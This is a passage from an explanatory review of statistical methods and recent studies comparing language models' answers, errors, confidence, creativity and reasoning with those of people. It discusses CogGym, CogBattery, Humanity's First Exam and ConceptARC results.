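Kappa is also imprecise. With the 100 items in the worked example, the 95% confidence interval around 0.375 runs from about 0.15 to 0.60. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per participant and an accuracy of about 75%, and never more than 90%. They estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new sets of items at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa each time. When they did this for an earlier comparison of 52 networks, they still found that people resemble each other more than networks resemble people, but they could not confirm many of the differences between networks.

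Error consistency also counts two wrong answers as agreement, even if the answers are different. If a person says that 17 × 6 is 112 and a model says it is 96, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a version that compares the actual answers and accounts for the probability a model gives to each option. This version is better suited to finding shared mistakes, but researchers can't use it in full with models whose probabilities are hidden.

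### Confidence

A model can be right as often as people but worse at recognising when it is wrong. Average confidence minus accuracy shows whether someone is overconfident in general. It doesn't show whether they are more confident when they are right, because someone who is 80% sure of every answer and gets 80% right has a perfect score. Type-2 AUROC does measure this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If the right answers received 90 and 70 and the wrong ones 80 and 60, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers. The result also depends on how confidence is measured. Hou and colleagues found that models' token probabilities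 separated right from wrong answers better than their stated confidence did. When they asked models to bet on their answers instead, many always chose the same letter, whichever bet it stood for.

### When a test finds no difference

A small or noisy study can miss a large difference, so a non-significant result doesn't show that people and a model are alike, though researchers often conclude that it does. Suppose a model scores 4 points higher than people, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 16. The difference isn't significant, since the interval includes zero, but the model could easily be 10 points better.

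The same problem affects comparisons between groups of people. Kamath and colleagues found no significant differences between the rating distributions of their original participants and those of the new groups, and cited this as evidence that the ratings were reproducible. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two groups in the share of answers at or below any point on the scale. With about 30 people in each group, that gap has to reach roughly 35 percentage points to be significant. The near-perfect correlations between the groups' average ratings are much better evidence of reproducibility, though only for the averages.

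Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, say 5 points in either direction, and then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large or larger. The most common version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction, which is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5.

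An interval from −2 to 4 would pass, which supports the claim that any difference is too small to matter. The interval in the earlier example would fail, so that study is inconclusive. An interval from 1 to 3 would also pass, even though the difference is statistically significant. A very precise study can detect a difference too small to matter.

The result of an equivalence test depends on the chosen margin, and a wide enough margin makes almost anything equivalent. Researchers should set the margin before they see the data and justify it. One sensible choice is the difference they would tolerate between two groups of people.

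### Open-ended answers

None of these measures can be applied directly to a story or a list of ideas, because there are no ratings or right answers to compare. Researchers can turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers produced by a neural network that has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of two texts, the distance between them is:

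- cosine distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. A distance of 0 means the arrows point the same way, and larger distances mean the texts have less in common.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, used this method to compare 102 people with models from 2024 on three creativity tests. In one, participants list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as using a book as a doorstop or a fly swatter (Duke University, *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*). In another, they start from a given word and repeatedly write down the next word that comes to mind. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

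The researchers tested 22 models but used only seven in the main comparison, one from each developer, so that closely related models wouldn't exaggerate the similarity. For each prompt, they joined all of a participant's answers into one text and measured its distance from every other participant's text.

| Average distance between participants | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
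| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as people, scoring slightly higher on two of the tests and slightly lower on the other, but as a group their answers were much less varied than people's. A researcher who scored only individual answers would have missed this difference. The published version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same conclusion.

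Part of the gap could come from the form of the answers. The models at first wrote longer answers than people, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the lengths were similar. They also repeated the analysis using only one-word answers, where the average distance was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half as large as before. Wenger and Kenett conclude that form has only a small effect. It may matter more than that, given how much the gap shrank, although keeping only one-word answers also removes a lot of content.

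When researchers told the models to be as bold as possible and promised $200 for the highest score, the distance for unusual uses rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below people's.

The statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. Seven models form 21 pairs, and every model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. Treating them as separate observations produces extremely small p-values. The differences are large enough that the conclusion probably holds, but a bootstrap that resamples whole models and people would be better.

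The study also found no significant difference between five models from the Llama family, which had an average distance of 0.441, and unrelated models, which averaged 0.445. Wenger and Kenett describe the related models as slightly less varied because of the shape of the distribution, though the averages don't support this. They calculated that the test had only a 1% chance of detecting a difference, so it can't show that the two groups are equally varied either.

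### What embeddings miss

Embedding distance is useful only to the extent that it matches the differences readers notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to judge 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with their ratings of how similar the answers were in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding network, raised this to 0.606. The correlation with similarity in form, such as length and the use of lists, was only 0.140 and not significant. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but people rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

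Qiu and colleagues then measured how alike 18 models were in 25 different ways. For each measure, they compared the average distance between answers from different models with two reference levels, the distance between repeated answers from one model and the distance between random answers to any prompts:

- N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

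An N of 1 means that different models are no further apart than two runs of the same model, and an N of 0 means that they are as far apart as random answers. For embeddings, N was 0.905, which makes the models seem almost interchangeable. For BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, it was 0.341, and for the way answers ended, it was 0.101. The models often made similar points but worded and presented them differently.

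These results show that "models give similar answers" is too vague a claim for open-ended text. Researchers need to specify whether they mean topic, detailed content, wording or layout, and check the measure against human judgements of that feature. The results don't overturn Wenger and Kenett's finding, since Qiu and colleagues didn't compare models with people, and lists of single words leave less room for differences in form.

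### Reasoning length and response time

People usually take longer over harder questions, and reasoning models usually write more before answering them. If both spend longer on the same items, the same things may be difficult for both. Andrea de Varda and colleagues made the best-known case for this in their 2025 paper *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. The measure is the correlation across items between people's average response time and the number of tokens in the model's reasoning. Researchers usually take logarithms of both first, so that a few very slow answers don't dominate.

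Reading time can create a correlation by itself. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the length of an item had a correlation of 0.669 with response time. A partial correlation removes the part that length can explain. If x is response time, y is reasoning length and z is item length, it is:

- partial r = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

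Suppose response time and reasoning length have a correlation of 0.5, and question length has a correlation of 0.67 with response time and 0.6 with reasoning length. The partial correlation, controlling for question length, is about 0.17, so question length accounts for most of the apparent match. In the study, a clear relationship remained after this correction for GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

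The match doesn't appear in every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented words and found no general relationship between how long models reasoned and how long people took to respond, although OpenAI's o4-mini did reason longer about the words that took people longer. Kamath and colleagues also found weak correlations for judgements of likelihood.

Critics questioned what the original finding could show about reasoning. In their published replies, de Varda and colleagues argued that the match is worth explaining in its own right, and that a model's written reasoning can reflect how much thinking a problem takes even if it doesn't accurately record how the model reached its answer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which applied the method to decisions about removing online content, likewise warns that a correlation doesn't establish a connection between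 the steps people and models take. It also examines whether harder cases increase effort in both. This is more informative than a correlation alone because it tests a possible reason for the match.

The number of tokens is a rough measure of effort, because a model may repeat itself and its developer may have trained it to be brief. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that raising or lowering the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models did not change how well their reasoning length matched human effort. This suggests that the match is not just a product of one budget setting, at least in that family of models.

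### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim | Measure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model is better or worse at the task | Accuracy gap, or d′ for yes-or-no answers | A confidence interval |
| A change in the prompt affects both alike | Difference between condition effects | A scale fixed in advance and results for each condition |
| The model's answers rise and fall with people's | R² across items | Split-half reliability and the direction of the correlation |
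| The model reproduces the range of human answers | Wasserstein distance for scales, Jensen–Shannon divergence for categories | The distance between two human groups of similar size |
| The model's answers are as varied as people's | Entropy | A separate check that the answers themselves are similar |
| Both fail on the same items | Kappa | Similar accuracies, many items and the kappa between people |
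| The model can tell when it is right | Type-2 AUROC | Both right and wrong answers |
| Any difference is too small to matter | Equivalence test | A justified margin, fixed in advance |
| Models' open-ended answers are more alike than people's | Embedding distance, with separate measures of wording and form | Answers of similar length and a check against human ratings |
| Both spend more effort on the same items | Partial correlation of reasoning length and response time | A correction for the length of the item |

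## How closely do current AI systems match people's answers?

How closely models seem to match people can depend heavily on the task used to compare them. Two projects from 2026 reduce this problem by using many tasks. For CogGym, published in September, Wu and colleagues worked with more than 30 laboratories to gather 258 experiments from 100 papers, which they gave to 50 models. For CogBattery, published in July, Hou and colleagues compared 54 models with people on 13 laboratory tasks. CogGym provides much broader evidence on how closely models' answers match people's, while CogBattery provides more detail about the kinds of mistakes models and people make.

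### The overall fit

CogGym's experiments mostly test common sense, such as judging what made a machine turn on, who deserves blame for an accident, or what another person knows. Many of the questions have no right answer. The models' prompt came from the same specification as the page shown to people, but it also told the models they were participants in a cognitive science experiment and usually asked for a brief reason after each answer. Models with a reasoning mode used it.

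The table gives R² averaged across experiments. The human reference estimates how well a second group of people, as large as the first, would predict the first group's averages.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average of all models tested | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

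On text, several models scored fairly close to Gemini, including Claude Opus 4.7 (0.55), GLM 5.2 (0.53), Grok 4.3 (0.52) and GPT-5.2 (0.51). On video it had few competitors, because only Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen models had video results.

The video figure of 0.43 also looks doubtful. Wu and colleagues report separate results for the experiments with enough individual answers to estimate how consistent people are. Gemini's R² was only 0.23 on the 62 video experiments in this group, so it would have to average about 0.97 on the other 23 for both figures to be right, which is higher than the human reference. One of the figures is probably wrong, or Wu and colleagues calculated the two differently. The same restriction hardly changed Gemini's results on text (0.59) and images (0.53).

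R² compares averages, so Wu and colleagues also measured how far the models' response distributions were from people's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The best models scored 0.10 on text, 0.15 on images and 0.25 on video, while two halves of the human sample differed by 0.05 to 0.07. Spreading answers evenly over all the options would have scored 0.29 on video, only slightly worse than the best model.

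These distances come from distributions that the models stated in words when asked to predict how a group of people would answer. The models' own answers over repeated runs varied less than people's did, with GPT-5.2 showing 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%. When Wu and colleagues used Gemini's repeated runs instead of its predictions, its median distance from people on text rose from 0.11 to 0.29, about what an even spread of answers would give. Gemini can predict fairly well how much people will disagree about a written question, but running it many times doesn't reproduce that disagreement.

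### Could faulty experiments explain the gap?

A low R² might mean that the original human data were unreliable or that the researchers made a mistake in converting the experiment. To check, Wu and colleagues repeated 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 people on Prolific. The new participants used pages generated from the same specifications as the models' prompts, so a badly converted question should have changed their answers too. Their answers matched the original participants' with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

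The 0.84 is a more realistic target for a model than the references above 0.9 because it includes the effects of recruiting different people at a different time, often only 30 per experiment, and of any small flaws in the conversion. Gemini falls 0.22 short of it, a smaller gap than in the headline figures but still a substantial one.

Few of the 15 experiments had results close to the average. In three, Gemini matched the original participants slightly better than the new participants did. In two of the video experiments, Gemini's R² was 0.15 and 0.21, compared with 0.82 and 0.92 for the new participants.

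If the models saw the experiments during training, their answers could look more human than they would on new material. Wu and colleagues gave models without internet access the materials from 175 published experiments and asked them to name the paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29, Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. Models tended to match people better when their guesses were closer to the real title, but the correlations were only about 0.1 and not statistically significant.

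This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model may have trained on an experiment without being able to recall its title. With this many experiments, a measured correlation of 0.1 is also compatible with a true value as high as about 0.26. But contamination cannot easily explain the gap between models and people, since memorising human results should have made that gap smaller.

### Where the answers differ

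Gemini did worst on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. Otherwise, an experiment's topic is a poor guide to how well a model will do. Wu and colleagues found that the same model's fit could range from nearly perfect to near chance across experiments on the same topic, even within the same paper. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, so switching to another company's model would probably not help much.

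Wu and colleagues describe four items on which people largely agreed with each other but the models answered very differently. They looked for the most extreme cases, so these items aren't typical, but they show that a mismatch can arise in several ways.

In one task, participants see a cloth draped over an object and choose which of two uncovered objects is underneath. Twenty-eight of 29 people chose the bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose the table in all ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine. Gemini explained that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs. The models were wrong, apparently because they matched the outline of the cloth without considering how it would hang.

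A second item shows a map of an island where pirates walk straight to the spot where they dig, passing close to a treasure map without picking it up. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, and rated their knowledge at 82 out of 100. GPT-5.2 averaged 36. In one explanation, it incorrectly wrote that the pirates had made a detour to get the map. The item is supposed to test reasoning about other minds, but in that answer the model had already misread the picture. Some of Gemini's runs described the scene correctly and gave ratings of 80 to 85, close to people's.

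The other two items involve no pictures. In one, a man who has bought a laptop says, "It cost $51," and participants divide 100% among ten possible prices. People gave only about 19% to $51 and spread most of the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000, as if he might be joking or exaggerating. Gemini gave 100% to $51 every time. Claude gave it 90–95% in five runs and rated all the prices equally in the other five, so none of its answers was near its average of about 50%.

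In the last item, a program has produced the numbers 15, 39 and 35, and the question is whether it is likely to produce 41 next. Every model answered yes on every run, because all the numbers are odd. Only two of 11 people answered yes. People in this task seem to combine possible rules with a preference for numbers like those they have already seen. Neither answer is wrong, and a sample of 11 leaves a lot of doubt about what most people would say.

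### Larger models and newer models

Among open models, whose size is public, larger ones matched people better. Fit correlated with the logarithm of the number of parameters at about 0.7 to 0.8 for all three kinds of material. Within the Qwen3.5 generation, R² on text rose from 0.12 with 2 billion parameters to 0.30 with 4 billion, 0.35 with 9 billion and 0.49 with 35 billion.

Newer models tend to be larger, so Wu and colleagues estimated the effects of release date and size together. After they accounted for size, a later release date didn't significantly predict a better fit on text or images, and it predicted a gain of only 0.026 a year on video. Among OpenAI's closed models, the fit on text barely changed between GPT-4o, released in 2024, and GPT-5.2 (0.52 and 0.51), but the fit on images rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

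Over the same period, models came close to the maximum score on well-known tests of mathematics, science and programming. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because developers can automatically check answers in these subjects and reward the right ones during training. Developers have no comparable way to check answers about how much blame someone deserves.

Centaur, the only model in CogGym trained on people's answers, didn't do especially well. It is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers trained on data from psychology experiments. It scored 0.42 on text, below the 0.48 of the version that Meta trained to follow instructions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human data, because Centaur started from the pre-trained network and never had Meta's post-training.

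### The same effect with different errors

An R² for a whole experiment may not show how closely a model matches people in each condition. Hou and colleagues therefore compared models with people condition by condition, using tasks that psychologists designed to produce a particular effect. In the 2-back task, for example, people make more mistakes on lures (letters that appeared recently, but not exactly two letters earlier) than on other non-matching letters.

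Another example is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word, such as "red" printed in blue, and have to name the ink colour. Reading the word interferes with naming the colour, so people make more errors when the two conflict. In the version for models, a written label gives the colour, and the model has to report the label and ignore the word.

A third task tests confidence. Participants answer general-knowledge questions with two options, in French, and say how sure they are.

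| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: ordinary non-matching letters called matches | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| 2-back: "match" responses to real matches minus those to lures | 36.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Stroop: accuracy when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop: accuracy when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Stroop: answered with the word when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |
| General knowledge: average confidence minus accuracy | 7.1 points | 20.0 points |
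| General knowledge: type-2 AUROC | 0.714 | 0.573 |

Hou and colleagues found that lures and conflicting words cause more errors in both people and models, but the error patterns differ in the 2-back task. People mostly reject ordinary letters and sometimes accept a lure, whereas models accept many letters of every kind and barely distinguish a real match from a lure. Confusing recent letters in memory could explain the human pattern, but not why a model would accept a letter that hadn't appeared recently.

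Some models may not have been doing the 2-back task at all, as Hu and Lewis found with Qwen. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 32 models that answered "match" more often to real matches than to other letters, by a statistically significant margin. The excess of false alarms remained, at 26.6 percentage points. But 19 of the 32 still had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on matches and non-matches) below 60%, when guessing would give 50%. The result is good evidence that these models' errors differ from people's, but much weaker evidence about the errors of a model that can do the task.

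The confidence results depend on how confidence is measured. Hou and colleagues could compare the probabilities of the two options on at least half the questions for 41 models. In those models, the probabilities gave a type-2 AUROC of 0.763, slightly better than people's stated confidence. The probabilities contained information that the models' stated confidence didn't reflect. Betting was no better as a measure, since 37 of the 54 models made the same bet every time. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, always bet low even though it got 86.7% of the underlying questions right.

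### What CogBattery's comparison leaves out

Hou and colleagues took the human results from earlier studies and didn't test anyone on the text versions. Some of the differences may therefore come from adapting the tasks to text. In the original Stroop task, the word competes with a colour that people can see. The text version creates a different kind of conflict because the model has to pick between two written words.

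Memory tasks changed even more when converted to text. In one, people hear a list of 16 words five times and recall what they can after each reading. They recalled 7.2 words at first and improved by about 1.5 each time. Models recalled 13.5 on the first attempt and never improved, because the list stayed in their input and they only had to copy it. Giving people the text versions, with the list still visible, would show how much of the difference remains.

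The human data for most of the tasks also came from different studies, and nobody took all 13 tasks, so the results can't show whether people who do well on one task usually do well on another, except within a few groups who took several. For models, familiar labels such as "working memory" did little to help predict scores. Adding a model's scores on tasks with the same label made predictions of its other scores only 3% more accurate, and about 15% of random groupings improved predictions at least as much.

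The choice of models matters more for the averages in the table. All 54 were open models, and 51 answered without reasoning first. Only the three reasoning models distinguished real matches from lures better than people did. Only nine models had 27 billion parameters or more. In those nine, the Stroop effect was 4.3 points larger than in people, a difference that could be due to chance. Their excess of false alarms on the 2-back task was still large, at 35.1 points, but with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 64.

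Larger models were consistently closer to people in CogGym, but not in CogBattery. People's mistakes help reconcile the two findings. In CogBattery's go/no-go task, participants press a key for one colour and hold back for another. People pressed when they shouldn't have 21.4% of the time, but none of the nine largest models ever did, so their greater accuracy made them less like people.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

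Both projects provide little evidence about whether a model that gets an easy question right will do so every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that people find simple. In one, the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. In another, it has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture.

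*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 families of four questions, each made up of an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under a lenient rule that required only one correct answer in four tries, they scored 100%. Under the strictest rule, a model passed a family only if it answered all four questions correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in all. The same five models passed an average of 85.8% of families under this rule, and the weakest of the 18 scored more than 80 points lower than under the lenient rule.

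If a model answered each question correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes were random, it would get 16 right in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If it always failed the same 3% of families and always passed the rest, its pass rate would be 97%. The actual figure, 85.8%, lies between these, so the mistakes cluster in certain families but still vary from one try to the next.

People would lose points under this rule too. Someone who got one question in a hundred wrong, at random, would pass about 85% of families, roughly the same as the best models. Even if most people can answer a question, they may not answer it and its variants correctly all 16 times, especially if they get bored. A fair comparison needs people's results both on single questions and under this rule.

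The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also favours people. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, it was easy for people, and a model's failure on it looked absurd. These criteria are reasonable for finding weaknesses, but they make the exam a collection of known weaknesses in models instead of a sample of everyday questions. If researchers instead collected sums that are easy for models and that at least one of five people had got wrong, people would look unreliable.

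Selection also affects comparisons between models. The five models used for screening were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The questions were chosen partly because these models had failed them, which gives later models an advantage. Future versions of the test may have the same bias. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes a public contest to collect more everyday questions that models still get wrong.

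The types of mistake are informative despite the selection. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. According to Rojas, 31% of the wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with text. The results fit the pirate and bicycle items in CogGym, where the models seem to have misread the picture in some of their answers.

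### Do models differ from people because they are better?

Some mismatches, including the go/no-go result, occur because models perform better than people. But a model can do better than people on one version of a task and worse on another. When Hou and colleagues asked for nine digits in the original order, models got 75.0% right and people 32.7%, but for three digits in reverse order, models got 61.1% right and people 96.1%. The digits stayed visible to the models, which explains the first result but makes the second more surprising. Models were also less accurate than people on the conflicting Stroop items and the general-knowledge questions, so better performance can't explain those mismatches.

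Wu and colleagues tested whether AI answers differ from people's mainly because the AI is more capable, using the 11 CogGym experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that wasn't significant. The better Gemini did relative to people, the more closely its answers matched theirs, with a correlation of 0.72. If greater capability were the main cause of mismatch, the correlation should have been negative.

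The correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only 11 experiments (95% confidence interval: 0.19 to 0.93). Wu and colleagues also deliberately looked for experiments where people do nearly as well as possible, which leaves a model little room to outperform them. In such experiments, a weak model differs from people because it makes more mistakes, so its answers become more like theirs as it improves.

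Studdiford and Lupyan, by contrast, found that more accurate models were less human-like. In Athreya and Malladi's study of silhouettes, most models that were more accurate than people made different mistakes than people did. These results needn't contradict CogGym's. Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly. A model that improves from 30% to 60% becomes more like them, but if it then reaches 100%, it becomes less like them. Whether models become more human-like as they become more accurate therefore depends on how accurate people are and how accurate the models already are.

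Most CogGym questions have no agreed right answer, so differences between models' and people's answers to them can't be explained by the models being better at the task. For example, Gemini takes the price of the laptop literally, but this doesn't show that it is more logical than people, because the speaker may well have been joking, in which case the literal reading is wrong.

### Which models these results cover

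The models in CogGym came out between April 2024 and April 2026. The newest from the largest American companies were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. CogGym doesn't cover GPT-5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, and CogBattery doesn't cover any closed models.

Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam, passing 92.4% of families under the strict rule. That result measures reliability on questions with right answers, and it doesn't show whether the model would judge blame or interpret a remark as people do. Wu and colleagues built CogGym so that researchers can run the same experiments on later models, and running them on GPT-6.2 Astra would be the most direct way to find out.

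## Do matching answers show the same way of thinking?

Suppose researchers ask people which of two cities has more inhabitants, and most people choose the name they have heard more often. They pick Tokyo over Nara, which is right, and Venice over Chongqing, which is wrong by many millions. A language model gives the same two answers, and the researchers want to know whether it also chooses by familiarity.

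The Tokyo answer can't help them, because a model that remembered population figures would give it too. The Venice answer is more informative. Suppose a model that remembered the figures would say "Venice" 5% of the time, through some slip, and a model that went by familiarity would say it 90% of the time. The answer is then 18 times as likely if the model goes by familiarity. The general rule is:

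- odds of a shared process after a match = odds before it × P(match if the process is shared) / P(match if it isn't)

If the odds were even beforehand, one answer of "Venice" raises them to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. A hundred answers like "Tokyo" would leave the odds unchanged, as long as both kinds of model were equally likely to give them.

But the figure of 18 depends on which alternative process the researchers have in mind. A model that picked the city with the more famous buildings would also say "Venice". Researchers can't list every alternative, so matching answers support a shared process only over the alternatives they have considered. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) lists "interpreting alignment as explanation" among six fallacies about replacing human participants with models.

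Mismatched answers can mislead too, because the same process can give different answers under different demands. Asked which city has more people, someone who knows the populations may choose Chongqing when she has time to think and Venice when she has one second to press a key.

Comparing answers is better for ruling out mechanisms than for supporting them. If a proposed mechanism predicts one pattern of answers and another appears under fair conditions, the proposal is wrong or incomplete. For example, confusion between recent letters can't explain why models in CogBattery accepted letters that hadn't appeared recently. Lewis and Mitchell's results with rearranged alphabets count against the idea that GPT-4, when answering without code, used a method that works for letters in any order. To support a particular mechanism, researchers need evidence beyond the answers.

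### Asking for the rule behind an answer

One way to check is to ask for an explanation. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles that are like those in ARC-AGI-1 but easier, and that cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Three reasoning models from 2025 had to give the answer grid and the rule they had used. The human grids and rules came from an earlier study.

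In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number assigned to each colour, and remove the first two. This fits all the examples, but the numbers were arbitrary. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-smallest number, which happened to be right.

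The table shows how often people and models got the grid right, and what kinds of rules came with the right grids. The models received the puzzles as text and could run programs.

| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right grids | 73% | 76% | 60% | 55% |
| Intended rule | 91% | 73% | 72% | 80% |
| Unintended rule that fits the examples | 4% | 21% | 20% | 10% |
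| Rule that doesn't fit the examples | 5% | 6% | 8% | 9% |

o3 looks about as accurate as people when only the grids are compared, but its rules suggest that it more often reached the right grid without using the intended idea. However, the 91% for people leaves out the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those answers came from the intended idea, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as for o3 and Gemini. That assumption is extreme, but the true gap could be well below 18 points.

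People also saw coloured pictures, while the models received rows of numbers. People could not sort shapes by colour number because they never saw the numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if they did. When o3 received pictures, it still gave the intended rule for 70% of its correct grids, so the number format does not seem to explain the shortcuts. However, the models often ran image-processing programs to read the pictures, so o3 may have been working from numbers again.

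The picture version also shows that a model can have the right idea and still give a wrong answer. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. For Gemini, the figures were 24% and 6%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place.

In every condition that Beger and colleagues checked, more than 90% of the models' grids agreed with the rule given with them, even when both were wrong, so the rules were probably related to the answers. But the rules may not describe how the models reached those answers. The required format put the rule before the grid, so a model could have written a rule and then followed it, however it had first arrived at the idea. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell, who worked on the study, calls stated rules "only a first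 approximation" to an explanation.

The models' rules also changed between runs. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, each model gave a rule in the same category all three times for only 54–56% of the puzzles. A single rule is therefore poor evidence of how a model generally solves a puzzle. Nobody has measured how often people would change their rules if they repeated the puzzles.

Researchers can check whether a solver found the intended rule, without relying on its explanation, by testing it on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on less than 24% of the puzzles. A solver that has the intended rule and applies it carefully should get all ten, so the models must often have used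 a rule that worked only for some grids or made mistakes in applying the right one.

### Same verdict, unrelated reasons?

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons behind judgements of whether a news site is reliable. Six models first classified 2,286 English-language sites from the text of their home pages. They agreed with the rating service NewsGuard on 85–97% of the sites it considers unreliable, but two of them also classified as unreliable about a third of the sites it considers reliable.

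Fifty Italian speakers with no training in fact-checking then judged Italian sites in a laboratory. They chose five of six criteria and ranked them. After looking at each site's home page and up to two articles, they scored the site on each criterion and said whether it was reliable. Only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the same steps, using a chain of AI agents that each handled part of the task. Both the participants and Gemini judged 27 of the sites.

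Gemini and people both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini also put openness about ownership among its top three criteria, while people rarely chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. Gemini rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable.

In the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi argues that models often match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) also describe a sharp divergence between people and models in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*.

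The best case for this view starts from the premise that judging a source requires comparing what it reports with what happened. A model given only the text of a home page can't do that, so its correct verdicts must depend on something that usually accompanies reliability, such as a sober tone or a good reputation. Loru and colleagues' results fit this account. On F1, an accuracy measure where 1 means perfect agreement with NewsGuard, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the home page and 0.78 with only the web address. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models could therefore reach most of their verdicts without any text from the site.

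The models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues suggest that extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models overgeneralise from one to the other. Someone who checked the reports would have no reason to make this mistake. If Quattrociocchi is right, models should agree with experts much less wherever style and reputation are poor guides to accuracy.

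This is a good argument about how the models judged the sites, but the claim that people judge them differently has much less support. People know the reputations of news sites too, and nobody tested how well they would do with only the address. In the laboratory, their verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's, so if they were checking facts, it didn't bring their verdicts into line with NewsGuard's. They also gave only scores and a yes or no, without written reasons, so the experiment can't show that they compared reports with events or with their own experience. Loru and colleagues attributed people's choice to put accuracy first to deliberate reasoning and Gemini's to word associations, but the rankings were the same, so that difference comes from the interpretation.

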